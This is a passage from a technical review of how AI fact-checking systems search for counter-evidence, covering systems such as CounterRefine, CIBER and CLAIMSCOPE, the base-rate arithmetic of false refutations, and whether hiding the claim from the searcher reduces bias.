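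The revision prompt also suits this benchmark unusually well. Many TruthfulQA questions have a sceptical correct answer, so a prompt that tells the model its draft was wrong and asks it to be cautious will often move it toward that answer. One question asks whether people eaten by a wolf can be rescued. The draft mentioned legends in which they can, and the revision described this as fantasy. The same prompt could make answers worse on a benchmark where most of the drafts are true.

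GPT-4o both wrote the answers and graded them. The paper's only author, an independent researcher, released neither the code nor the stored collections, which contain other publishers' text. Other researchers therefore can't rerun the experiment exactly and would have to reimplement it to make the missing comparisons.

### CounterRefine: searching with the draft answer

*CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) adds the draft answer to the question and searches again, with no terms in the query that request refutation. It does this on the theory that a specific candidate will bring up documents that confirm it or rule it out.

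In one example, the question is who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the draft answer is Collin Roesler. The system runs three more searches: the original question, the question followed by "Collin Roesler", and "Collin Roesler" alone. The results include a list of winners with Annick Bricaud for 2018, and the system changes its answer.

This is a positive test in Klayman and Ha's sense, because the query targets sources that would confirm the draft if it were true. It works here because a list of prizewinners can show just as easily that the name is wrong. The third type of query, the answer by itself, is more doubtful. CounterRefine uses it for questions about people, places, dates and numbers, but a search for a bare year such as "1942" is unlikely to find anything useful.

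The system then combines all the snippets and asks the model to keep the draft or revise it, with instructions to revise only if the evidence strongly supports a different or more exact answer. Fixed rules check every proposed revision. The system rejects the revision and keeps the draft if, for example, the model cites no evidence, the answer to a question about a date contains no date, or the new answer shares too few words with the cited snippet.

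Huang and Deng tested CounterRefine on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one undisputed answer each. Correct answers rose from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. The baseline was the same system without the second stage, which is a fairer comparison than FVA-RAG's because it shows how the second stage changed the draft answers.

In the Claude run, CounterRefine changed only 5.6% of answers. It corrected 180 wrong ones and made 8 right ones wrong. The other 50 or so changes didn't affect the grade. The gate therefore rarely did harm on these questions, but the system corrected only about one in nine of the roughly 1,570 wrong drafts.

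Some of the repairs had little to do with counter-evidence. CounterRefine changed the baseline's answer about when Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry joined the Muslim League from "1940s" to "1942". The second search made a vague answer precise, which is valuable on SimpleQA but differs from catching a false claim.

The harmful changes mostly came from evidence about a closely related fact. For a question about who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India, the draft correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, but the system changed the answer to Indira Gandhi because of a snippet about the government behind the appointment. In another case, it replaced a Colombian town's founding date with the date it became a municipality. A check for shared words cannot catch such errors because the wrong name or date appears in the cited snippet.

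#### What the ablation can and cannot tell

The second stage makes two or three extra searches and gives the model up to 20 snippets instead of 5. To find out which parts matter, Huang and Deng removed or replaced one component at a time (an ablation) on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

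| Version | Claude: exact match | Claude: F1 | GPT-5: exact match | GPT-5: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no second stage | 70.0 | 83.9 | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| Full CounterRefine | 76.0 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 84.9 |
| Second search repeats the original question only | 76.0 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 84.9 |
| Draft in the query, no rule-based check | 74.7 | 86.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 |
| Draft in the query, no tidying of the answer's format | 75.0 | 86.5 | 71.7 | 84.9 |
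| Reconsideration without the guarded step | 74.7 | 86.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 |

Putting the draft into the query added nothing here, since the version that just repeated the original question matched the full system on all four measures. Simple reconsideration replaces the guarded step with a plain second look and uses the same number of model calls. It recovered 4.7 points of Claude's 6.0-point gain and slightly more than the full gain for GPT-5. Huang and Deng acknowledge that the versions' results are close and that the test does not isolate a large contribution from any one part.

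However, the test could hardly have shown a benefit from better queries. Each question in this form of HotpotQA comes with a fixed set of paragraphs, normally ten, and the first search could already keep up to ten, so a second search could add little or nothing new. The ablation does show that a second look can raise scores without new evidence, at least on this task.

Huang and Deng did not run the ablation on SimpleQA, the benchmark where the draft-based queries could search the open web. The Jerlov example suggests that these queries sometimes help, but the second stage also repeats the original question, and the example doesn't show which of the three queries found the list of winners. Running SimpleQA with the same number of ordinary searches would show how much the draft adds.

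#### Why the fallback matters

CounterRefine rarely damages correct answers, in large part because it keeps the draft answer when a revision fails its rules. A rule that is too strict may block a repair, but it leaves a correct answer unchanged.

Other verifiers fall back on "not enough information", which can lower their accuracy. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a verifier that switches to this label whenever a verdict fails its rules. On 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%. With one search per claim, the system wrongly gave this label to 34 decidable claims across the three benchmarks, even though it had found the complete reference evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the judging model had abstained on 15, and the rules had overturned a definite verdict on the other 18.

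One of the reported cases concerns the false claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because the verdict contradicted the reasoning, the rules changed it to "not enough information". A search for counter-evidence could not have helped, because the model had already found that evidence and interpreted it correctly.

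### Different documents, similar verdicts

The Labor Day case raises the wider question of how often retrieving different documents, as a refuting search does, changes the verdict. Bakke and Heggelund (2025) came close to testing this directly in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, where they changed only the slant of the search text.

Their verifier was a smaller version of HerO, an open system that has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim and then searches for real documents that resemble it. The imaginary article may be full of errors, but it contains the sort of vocabulary a real one would.

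Bakke and Heggelund asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to write these articles in three ways: supporting the claim, refuting it, or giving a balanced account. The baseline prompt allowed any of these positions. They tested all four prompts on 500 claims from AVeriTeC. A verdict counts as correct in the table only if its evidence is also similar enough to the evidence human annotators found.

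| Search text | Change in "supported" verdicts (points) | Change in "refuted" verdicts (points) | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, any position | – | – | 0.518 |
| Supporting | +4.0 | −4.0 | 0.48 |
| Refuting | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.49 |
| Balanced | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.522 |

The slant changed which documents the system found. Bakke and Heggelund say that about half of the documents were unique to each version. They measured overlap as the number of documents two searches shared divided by the total number of different documents the two found. Overlap ranged from 0.42 between supporting and refuting texts to 0.56 between refuting and balanced ones. If the lists are the same length, an overlap of 0.42 means that about 41% of each list was unique, which is less than the half they report. The shared documents also appeared in a different order.

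The verdicts changed much less. The supporting texts changed each verdict's share by no more than four points, and the refuting texts by less than one. Individual verdicts may have changed more than these totals show, since opposite changes cancel out. For one claim, about the congressman Matt Gaetz and a hospice company accused of fraud, the baseline answered "not enough evidence", the supporting version found conflicting evidence, and the other two correctly refuted the claim. Bakke and Heggelund do not report how many individual verdicts changed.

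The Gaetz case also suggests a reason for the stability. Three of the four versions ranked the same three documents at the top, and the refuting version shared two of them. If the most relevant documents appear whatever the slant of the search, and most of the differences lie further down the list, the judge reads much the same evidence. Having documents clearly mattered, since the model answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of the claims without them, compared with 2.4% in the baseline.

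#### When the model refuses to argue one side

Another problem with the supporting version was that Llama often refused to write it. It refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims (18.8%), compared with two claims each for the refuting and balanced versions and five for the baseline. When asked to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, for example, it replied that it could not help.

Only 5.3% of the supporting articles were refusals, because the system writes eight for each claim. Still, the refusals make the supporting version a weaker test than it looks, and they may explain part of its low overlap with the others. If a model readily argues against a claim but refuses to argue for it, a search designed to cover both sides will be one-sided. Short search queries may lead to fewer refusals than whole articles, but Bakke and Heggelund did not test that.

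#### Extra searches that change nothing

Additional searches can also leave verdicts unchanged. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with several methods that decide whether to search again. The simplest asks the model which fact is still missing and searches for it. Another plans a list of questions, and a third lets an agent choose its own tools. All used the same 9-billion-parameter model, and none specifically looked for refutations.

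In the first test, the system searched small collections of the annotators' own evidence. One search returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so more searching could add almost nothing. The additional methods used two to nine times as many model calls but did not consistently improve the results.

The second test used the full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, and accuracy with the single search fell by 17 to 29 points. This time the additional searches changed what the judge read, but they did not recover the lost accuracy. In a later rerun, the simplest method gained one to four points and the others showed no clear benefit.

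One reason is that the judge could read at most eight passages, chosen for their relevance to the original claim, so a new document has to replace an old one that may have been needed. Counter-evidence that shares few words with the claim is also likely to be left out. A refuting search in such a system could find the City A traffic counts without the judge ever seeing them.

When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same system twice and the judge received identical requests, 20 of 293 verdicts changed. They therefore do not treat differences of up to four points as evidence that one method is better. Other systems may vary less between runs, but most of the differences in Bakke and Heggelund's table, and all those between the versions of CounterRefine's second stage, are no larger than four points.

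### Searching for the claim and its negation

A simple way to make a search two-sided is to run it once with the claim and once with the opposite claim. Biswas and Uzuner (2026) tried this in *Contradiction to Consensus* on four sets of claims about science, health and politics, with five language models as judges. They searched Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google separately, so the paper has 60 comparisons between searching with the claim alone and searching with both versions.

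Accuracy rose in 44 of the 60, fell in 15 and stayed the same in one. With Google, it rose in 18 of 20, by an average of 1.7 points. The largest Google gain was 5.7 points, for Llama 70B on scientific claims. All five models were slightly less accurate on the political claims with PubMed, which is unsurprising because it is a medical database.

The largest reported loss, a fall from 43% to 23% in Llama 70B's accuracy on scientific claims with Wikipedia as the source, looks like an error in the paper. All four figures for that result are identical to those for the same model and source on AVeriTeC, so someone may have copied them into the wrong row.

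The negations, which a language model wrote, are a weak point because some do not contradict the original claim. One published example turns "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which means the same thing. Another turns "a deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" into "a surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", but both could be true. Such queries add variety to the search, but they do not target evidence against the claim.

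The next step may undo some of the benefit. According to the published formula, the system discards any sentence that both searches returned, which could include the most relevant ones. It then ranks the rest by their similarity to the original claim, which again favours sentences worded like the claim.

Biswas and Uzuner therefore provide modest evidence that two different queries are better than one. They did not test a second query on the same side, such as a paraphrase of the claim, or the negation by itself. They also did not limit the searches by date, so Google could return articles that appeared after the claim, perhaps including a published fact-check of it.

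### CIBER: asking both ways about the same document

CIBER checks both sides of a claim at a later stage, when the model reads a document. In *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification*, Wang, Foulds and colleagues (2025) question the model about one scientific abstract in several ways. Agreeing probes ask whether the claim is true according to the abstract, and conflicting probes ask whether it is false. A consistent model should answer yes to one kind and no to the other, so inconsistent answers are a sign of uncertainty.

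The system puts each question ten times, reverses the answers to the conflicting probes, and combines the results. Its simplest method is a weighted average:

Score for "support" = α × (share of agreeing probes that support) + (1 − α) × (share of reversed conflicting probes that support)

It calculates the same score for "refute" and "neutral" and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose α is 0.7, and 80% of the agreeing probes and 40% of the reversed conflicting probes support the claim. The score for "support" is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. The full system also combines the answers in two more elaborate ways and takes a majority vote.

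Wang and colleagues tested CIBER on 240 abstracts about two claims, that human activity causes climate change and that vaccines cause autism. Half of the abstracts were real, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. The table gives accuracy on all 240 abstracts.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 51.9% | 56.3% |
| Agreeing probes only | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| Conflicting probes only | 45.4% | 54.6% |
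| Both | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Nearly all of the gain came from asking the supportive question many times and in different words. The refuting questions added another 1.9 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.6 for GPT-4, which is fewer than five abstracts for each model. With the much older GPT-2, accuracy was close to chance for every method.

The conflicting probes did badly partly because the program read only the first word of each reply. Asked whether a claim was false, GPT-3.5 sometimes replied "Yes" and sometimes "No", but gave much the same explanation each time, that the claim was not necessarily false. The program therefore recorded opposite verdicts. Wang and colleagues expect better results from a program that interprets the whole reply. Until someone tests one, CIBER mainly shows that repeated questioning helps and that negative questions need careful handling.

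### Is two-sided search better than refutation alone?

Bakke and Heggelund's experiment comes closest to a fair test, because every version generated the same number of articles and then went through the same steps. The balanced texts scored 0.522 and the refuting texts 0.49, a difference of about 16 claims in 500. That favours the two-sided approach, but three points could easily be noise. The baseline, which let the model take any position, scored within two claims of the balanced version.

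Xiao and Yu's instruction to seek disconfirming evidence worked better than their two-sided one, but they tested both instructions only on users' wrong beliefs, where looking only for refutations should work best. CIBER's two-sided questions did much better than its refuting questions alone, but they test how a model reads a document it already has, and misread replies exaggerate the gap. Biswas and Uzuner did not test a refutation-only version.

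The evidence is thin, but it slightly favours two-sided search for a verifier that sees both true and false claims. How far it applies depends on how many of the incoming claims are true, since that determines how much harm false refutations do.

It may matter more whether the decision uses evidence from both sides. FVA-RAG gathers passages for and against its draft, but it computes its contradiction score only from the passages its kill queries found. It adds the supporting passages back only after rejecting the draft, in a prompt that tells the model it was wrong. CounterRefine gives the model all the snippets before it decides whether to keep the answer. Suppose City A's traffic really had fallen by 30% and a kill query found an opponent's blog denying it. The blog alone could make FVA-RAG reject the true draft, even if the first search had found the official counts. CounterRefine's model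 would at least have both the counts and the blog before choosing.

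## When does searching for refutations overturn true claims?

One objection to designs that look for counter-evidence is that a system required to find fault will find some, whether or not the claim is true. Almost any disputed claim has critics, and a search for refutations returns what they wrote. This may partly explain why MiniMax M2.5 lost accuracy when Xiao and Yu told it to seek disconfirming evidence.

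Other kinds of AI reviewer show the same tendency. When language models rejected correct programs in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), they often gave confident reasons based on requirements nobody had stated or on speculative failures. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an adversarial AI checker of economic theory raised false alarms about mismatched conventions and demanded unnecessary generality, and a person had to separate these objections from the real errors.

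### The base rate of false claims

Whether such false alarms outweigh the benefits depends on what share of incoming claims are false. Suppose a check rejects 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. The table compares this check with accepting every claim.

| False claims per 100 | False claims rejected (gain) | True claims rejected (loss) | Net gain | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
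| 40 | 36 | 6 | +30 | 86% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | +10 | 69% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | −5 | 32% |

The check is equally good in every row, and only the mix of claims changes. Let q be the share of claims that are false, d the share of false claims that the check rejects, and f the share of true claims that it rejects. The net gain is dq − f(1 − q), which is zero when

q = f / (d + f) = 0.10 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.10

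So this check does more harm than good if fewer than 10% of claims are false. The formula gives both errors equal weight. The break-even share would fall to about 2% if accepting a false claim did five times as much harm as rejecting a true one, and rise to about 36% if rejecting a true claim were five times as harmful.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training language models, finds that verifiers built on language models mostly lean towards accepting answers. One exception, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in a test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. At those rates, it would make fewer errors than accepting every answer only if more than about 29% of answers were wrong.

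Benchmarks can hide how often a verifier overturns true claims, because many contain mostly false ones. Of the 100 AVeriTeC claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used, 66 are refuted and only 21 supported. A program that answered "refuted" every time would score 66%, one point more than their verifier. Encyclopedia articles and the answers of a fairly reliable AI system contain a much larger share of true claims, so a verifier used on them has more true claims to overturn.

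The same arithmetic applies to systems that revise a draft answer. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows that a second step improves accuracy only if

c > γ × p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of drafts that are right, c the share of wrong drafts that the step corrects, and γ the share of right drafts that it spoils. With 75% of drafts right, c must be more than three times γ. With 95% right, it must be more than 19 times γ.

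In one of Reitich's tests, the language model Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. A model that corrected and introduced errors at the same rates would have improved if its initial accuracy had been below about 59%.

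CounterRefine's threshold is much higher. At the rates implied by Huang and Deng's 180 repairs and 8 harmful changes, it would keep improving accuracy until about 97.5% of drafts were right. This assumes that the rates stay the same on other questions, and Reitich warns that they may not.

### When most of the claims are true

When contradictions are rare, a search for them can produce many false alarms relative to real finds, even if it wrongly flags only a small share of claims. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built CLAIRE, an agent that takes a fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. They ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed 23. CLAIRE wrongly flagged only about 3% of the 677 facts without a confirmed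 contradiction, but those 21 false alarms were almost half of its flags.

Even a source that really contradicts a claim may itself be wrong. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table wrongly dates the title's creation 23 years earlier. A verifier that rejected claims at the first contradiction would reject the correct date if it found that table.

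Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking benchmark built on Wikipedia, conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. A verifier that rejects a claim after finding one contradiction would therefore reject more supported claims as its search became more thorough, up to about 7% with a perfect search.

### How a search produces a false refutation

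#### Weak and satirical sources

A search for refutations can return a joke, a rumour or an angry blog post, and the judge may accept it as true. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, measured how well language models ignore bad sources. They generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, in styles ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction, and labelled each with a matching web address.

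In one task, each model received a single untrustworthy document among 15 irrelevant ones, with instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say so if it had no reliable answer. Every model still gave the untrustworthy document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most gave it nearly every time. In another task, the models also received a reliable document with a slightly different figure. They did much better on this task, especially those that reason at length before answering.

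A search that returns only objections puts the judge in the first situation, while one that also returns a good source puts it in the second. The study shows that models can be too quick to accept what they read. It did not use a search engine, so it does not show that refuting queries return worse sources. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes the same failure in assistants that search the web. Their answers can perfectly match cited evidence from a disinformation site. A check that only compares the verdict with the cited page would miss this.

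#### Documents about something slightly different

Suppose the claim is now the true one, that total traffic in City A fell by 12%. The press release with the 30% figure looks like a refutation, and it is easy to find because it has been copied so many times. But the 30% figure is for private cars in the morning peak, so both figures can be right.

All the systems that Semnani and colleagues tested often confused people or things that share a name. CLAIRE also wrongly flagged inconsistencies over rounded numbers, translated titles and facts from different periods. It sometimes treated beliefs as facts, flagging "Alice believes Earth is flat" as inconsistent with "Bob believes Earth is round".

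*Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of research on contradictory documents, names ambiguity as a root cause of such conflicts. For example, the question of which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first has different right answers in different countries. The CLAIRE agent has a "clarify" step that gathers context to distinguish similar names, and it performed best with both this step and one that explains technical terms.

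#### Search tools that barely register negation

Searching for evidence that a claim is false works best if the search tool can distinguish a statement from its opposite. Many tools use dense retrieval, which converts the query and each document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Passages on the same subject tend to have similar numbers even if they contradict each other.

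In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) made contradictory twins of real documents. A language model rewrote only the passage that supported a claim, so that it supported the opposite. For instance, one document said that a child's white blood cell count returned to normal after an infection, while its twin said that the count often stayed high. The researchers then compared the scores that search tools gave each document and its twin.

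When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25, a keyword method, scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two dense retrievers did so in 58% and 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of the pairs were imperfect. In a sample of 120, one human annotator judged that only 58% of the edited documents no longer supported the original claim, while another put the figure at 88%.

This is only indirect evidence about refuting queries, because the queries were general topics rather than claims or their negations. BM25 only compares words, so it probably favored the originals because they shared wording with the query. Still, the results suggest that a dense retriever could return much the same documents for "the charge cut traffic" and "the charge did not cut traffic".

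That would mostly cause a verifier to miss counter-evidence. It would cause false refutations only if a later step treated everything a refuting query returned as evidence against the claim. Ravishankara calls all the passages found by FVA-RAG's kill queries "anti-context", but the system's contradiction check guards against treating them all as counter-evidence.

#### A judge that trusts whatever it receives

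A judge that sees only the results of a search for refutations may treat them as a fair sample of the evidence. *FutureBench* (2026) tested a similar situation by giving models a question and a passage containing either the right answer or a planted wrong one. It compared an ordinary prompt with one that asked the model to verify.

With the ordinary prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 877 questions correctly whether the passage it saw was true or false. When asked to verify, it adopted the planted answer from the false passage and declined to answer with the true passage on 195 of those questions (22%). GPT-5.1 did the same on 186 of 958 questions (19%). One question was about the caucus that two members of the US Congress tried to form in 2021. When asked to verify, o4-mini accepted a false name for the caucus from the false passage and would not give the real name when the passage supported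 it.

Pavlíček and colleagues found that retrieving documents on a claim's subject can be enough to lead a verifier to an unjustified verdict. Their Wikipedia benchmarks include 65 claims that the evidence does not settle. When the verifier searched two small collections with nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, it correctly answered "not enough information" for 49 of the 65. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it gave that answer for only 14, and 48 of its 51 errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted".

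Both studies show that models can rely too heavily on the passages they are given, which makes false refutation likely. Neither study gave the judge documents collected by a search for refutations, so they don't measure how often false refutation happens.

### What is a failed search for refutation worth?

A verifier may also look for refutations and find none. This supports the claim only to the extent that the search would probably have found a refutation if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio, which an earlier section introduced, expresses this:

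LR = P(no refutation found, if the claim is true) / P(no refutation found, if the claim is false) = (1 − f) / (1 − d)

If a check rejects 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones, a true claim is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as likely to pass as a false one. If 60% of claims are true, the odds that a claim is true are 1.5 to 1 before the search. A search that finds no refutation raises them to 13.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%. If the check rejected only 20% of false claims, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and the probability would rise only to about 63%.

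Real searches vary just as widely. Pavlíček and colleagues' verifier searched all of Wikipedia and gave the judge the complete reference evidence for 54 of 66 claims in the FEVER benchmark. On 99 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, it delivered every page the annotators had cited in only 6 cases. If these were the chances of finding a refutation of a false claim, and true claims never produced one, the ratio would be 5.5 for FEVER and 1.06 for AVeriTeC. The second figure is probably too low, because a single page may be enough to refute a claim. Still, finding no refutation on the web is much weaker evidence that a claim is true than finding none in a collection known to contain the evidence.

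The number of searches the agent actually runs matters too. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of research agents that face misleading evidence, models an agent that may stop before each search and, if it continues, has at least some minimum chance of getting closer to a refutation. Suppose each search has a 30% chance of finding the refutation. An agent that always runs up to eight searches finds it 94% of the time. If the agent also has a 20% chance of giving up before each search, that falls to 54%. A log that records only the limit of eight would make a failure to find a refutation look far more informative than it was.

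Even a long search that finds no contradiction leaves some doubt. Semnani and colleagues' annotators read an average of 21 passages before calling a fact consistent with Wikipedia, and the paper notes that proving no contradiction exists is infeasible. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that a claim can also survive attempts to refute it because the proposer and the checker share the same mistake. Two language models trained on similar text could easily share one.

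### Four ways to protect true claims

#### Requiring stronger evidence before a revision

The simplest protection is to set a higher threshold for rejecting a claim or changing a draft. The right threshold depends on q, the share of claims that are false. If rejecting a true claim is as bad as accepting a false one, the verifier should reject a claim only when the evidence is more than (1 − q)/q times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. That ratio is 1.5 when 40% of claims are false and 19 when 5% are.

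*The Calibration Floor* (2026), a study of small models that correct their own answers, gives a formula for revising only drafts that look doubtful:

Gain = (1 − p) × T × r − p × F × h

As before, p is the share of drafts that are right. T is the share of wrong drafts that trigger a revision, and r is the share of those revisions that fix the draft. F is the share of right drafts that trigger a revision, and h is the share of those revisions that damage the draft.

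Suppose 95% of drafts are right, and revision fixes half of the wrong drafts it touches but damages a tenth of the right ones. Revising every draft would lower accuracy by 7 points. If a test flags 80% of the wrong drafts and 20% of the right ones, revising only the flagged drafts would raise accuracy by 0.1 points. The test prevents most of the damage to right drafts, but there are too few wrong drafts for revision to improve accuracy much.

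CounterRefine's fixed rules are a tested version of this idea with retrieved documents, but Huang and Deng do not show how many more right answers the system would have changed to wrong ones on SimpleQA without these rules.

#### Allowing an "undecided" verdict

A verifier that can answer "not enough evidence" can give that answer when an objection is weak, instead of rejecting the claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, reports that a judge without clear instructions treats evidence that doesn't mention a fact as evidence against it. Its prompt therefore allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that can't be true if the claim is true, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim says 1850.

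Researchers have tested this remedy more than the others, and it often removes more correct verdicts than wrong ones. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) paired each of three language models with a smaller model that detects support and contradiction, using a rule that favoured "not enough evidence". The rule fixed 11, 29 and 77 wrong verdicts for the three language models but overrode 133, 145 and 178 correct ones.

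Across ten judging models, Pavlíček and colleagues' rules for falling back on "not enough information" changed 57 correct verdicts to wrong ones, corrected 22 wrong verdicts, and replaced one wrong verdict with another in 35 cases.

The rule's design made a large difference. In the main experiment, a rule about conflicting evidence changed five verdicts, all of which had been wrong, and corrected three of them. Another rule, which checked claims about what someone had said, withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. It withheld one on the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program parsed "states" as a verb.

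These counts weight every error equally. For a true claim, "undecided" is usually less harmful than "false", so a designer may accept leaving more claims undecided in return for fewer false refutations.

#### Searching for support as well

A matching search for support could show the judge City A's official counts alongside the opponent's blog. The studies of two-sided search in the previous section partly tested this, but they reported overall accuracy or the share of each verdict, not how many false refutations the second search prevented. The best evidence that a second search would help is indirect. Models in *The SMeL Test* did much better when they had a reliable source to compare with the bad one.

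#### Demanding a counterexample that a program can check

In mathematics, a system can require a specific counterexample instead of accepting an argument alone, then calculate whether the claim fails in that case. *CLAIMSCOPE* (Akhtar, 2026) tested this on 72 tasks, 33 with valid claims and 39 with invalid ones.

One invalid claim is a formula for a sequence in which each number is the previous number times a constant, plus an input. If the constant is 2, every input is 1 and the sequence starts at 1, the next two numbers are 3 and 7. The formula gives 10 instead of 7, which refutes the claim.

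Akhtar had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, give a verdict on each claim, along with a counterexample if the verdict was "invalid". A program without access to the correct verdict then tested the counterexample and reported whether it worked and, if not, why. The model could then revise its answer. Akhtar compared this method with three other ways of rechecking an answer that used the same number of model calls.

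| Condition | Correct verdicts (of 72) | Valid claims called invalid (of 33) | Working counterexamples (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 46 | 26 | 15 |
| Critical review of its own answer | 44 | 26 | 12 |
| Instruction to seek a refutation | 46 | 26 | 14 |
| General warning that the counterexample may be wrong | 47 | 24 | 15 |
| Result of the program's check | 46 | 25 | 23 |

The first drafts rejected all 39 invalid claims, but also 26 of the 33 valid ones. The program's feedback corrected none of those 26 errors, and the count fell to 25 only because one revised answer was unreadable. The general warning, which contained no information about the particular claim, corrected two.

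The check correctly rejected the counterexamples for all 26 valid claims, 12 because they had the wrong format and 14 because they did not refute the claim, but the model kept its verdict. The feedback helped the model produce more working counterexamples to invalid claims. However, a simple rule that corrected one formatting error reached the same total of 23 without another model call.

Akhtar used the check only as advice. If the program had instead accepted "invalid" only with a working counterexample and treated every other claim as valid, then on the final counts it would have rescued all 26 valid claims and missed 16 invalid ones, raising the number of correct verdicts from 46 to 56. Because a working counterexample proves that a claim is false, this rule would cause no false refutations, and its break-even share of false claims would be zero, compared with 44% for the first drafts.

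The experiment used one small model with its long reasoning switched off, so the rate of 26 in 33 is weak evidence about stronger systems. The experiment also does not show that asking for refutations causes the bias, because the first drafts were already biased and telling the model to seek a refutation did not change the number. However, the answer form had spaces for a counterexample and a repair, which may have encouraged the model to find fault.

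A document cannot prove a claim false the way a calculation can, but a program can check that a quoted passage exists and that it refers to the same place, period and quantity as the claim. The press release about City A would pass the first check because it contains the 30% figure, but it should fail the second because that figure covers private cars in the morning peak and the claim is about all traffic.

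## Does hiding the claim or the draft answer from the searcher help?

Searching for refutations can bias a verifier against true claims as well as false ones. Blinding is meant to avoid bias in either direction by hiding the claim or the draft answer from the component that writes the queries. Without the claim, that component has no basis for slanting its queries for or against it, but it may also lack the information it needs to write relevant ones.

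Ordinary systems show the searcher everything. For example, the query-writing agent in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) builds its searches from the claim's keywords and names, plus synonyms and alternative phrasings.

### What a designer can hide

In a blinded design, a rewriter (usually a language model) reads the claim and turns it into a question for the searcher. The rewriter can remove a little of the claim or nearly all of it. The table shows four versions of the claim "City A's 2019 congestion charge cut traffic by 30%."

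| What the rewriter removes | Question for the searcher | What the searcher lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "Did the road-pricing scheme that City A started in 2019 reduce vehicle use by almost a third?" | The phrases that news sites copied from the press release |
| The number | "Did City A's 2019 congestion charge cut traffic, and by how much?" | The 30% figure |
| The number and direction | "How did traffic in City A change after the 2019 congestion charge?" | The figure, and the fact that the claim alleges a fall |
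| The number, direction and cause | "How did traffic in City A change after 2019?" | All of the above, and the charge itself |

The last question is the most neutral, but it gives the searcher no reason to look for studies of the charge, or for other explanations such as the metro line. The searcher also can't trace the 30% figure, so the judge may never learn that it describes only private cars in the morning peak.

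The phrase "after 2019" could also bring up figures for 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic in many cities, and a judge might take a 30% fall that year as support for the claim. It would be better to ask for total traffic on the same roads before and after the charge began, and to ask separately what else changed at the time.

The rewriter may also have to decontextualise the claim, which means adding the details a reader needs to understand it outside its original text. If an article says a charge "cut traffic by 30%", the question has to name the city and the year. Because decontextualising adds details and neutral rewriting removes them, the rewriter needs a rule about which details to keep. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, uses a prompt that shows the searcher the claim and forbids queries that omit key information such as the time, place, person, event or method.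 A rewriter with a similar rule could drop the 30% and the direction of the change, but it would have to keep the charge.

Information outside the claim, such as a draft answer, the claimant's identity, or the expected verdict, could bias a searcher. The prompt "check this suspicious claim" reveals the expected verdict, and so does a service that forwards only claims its users have reported as false.

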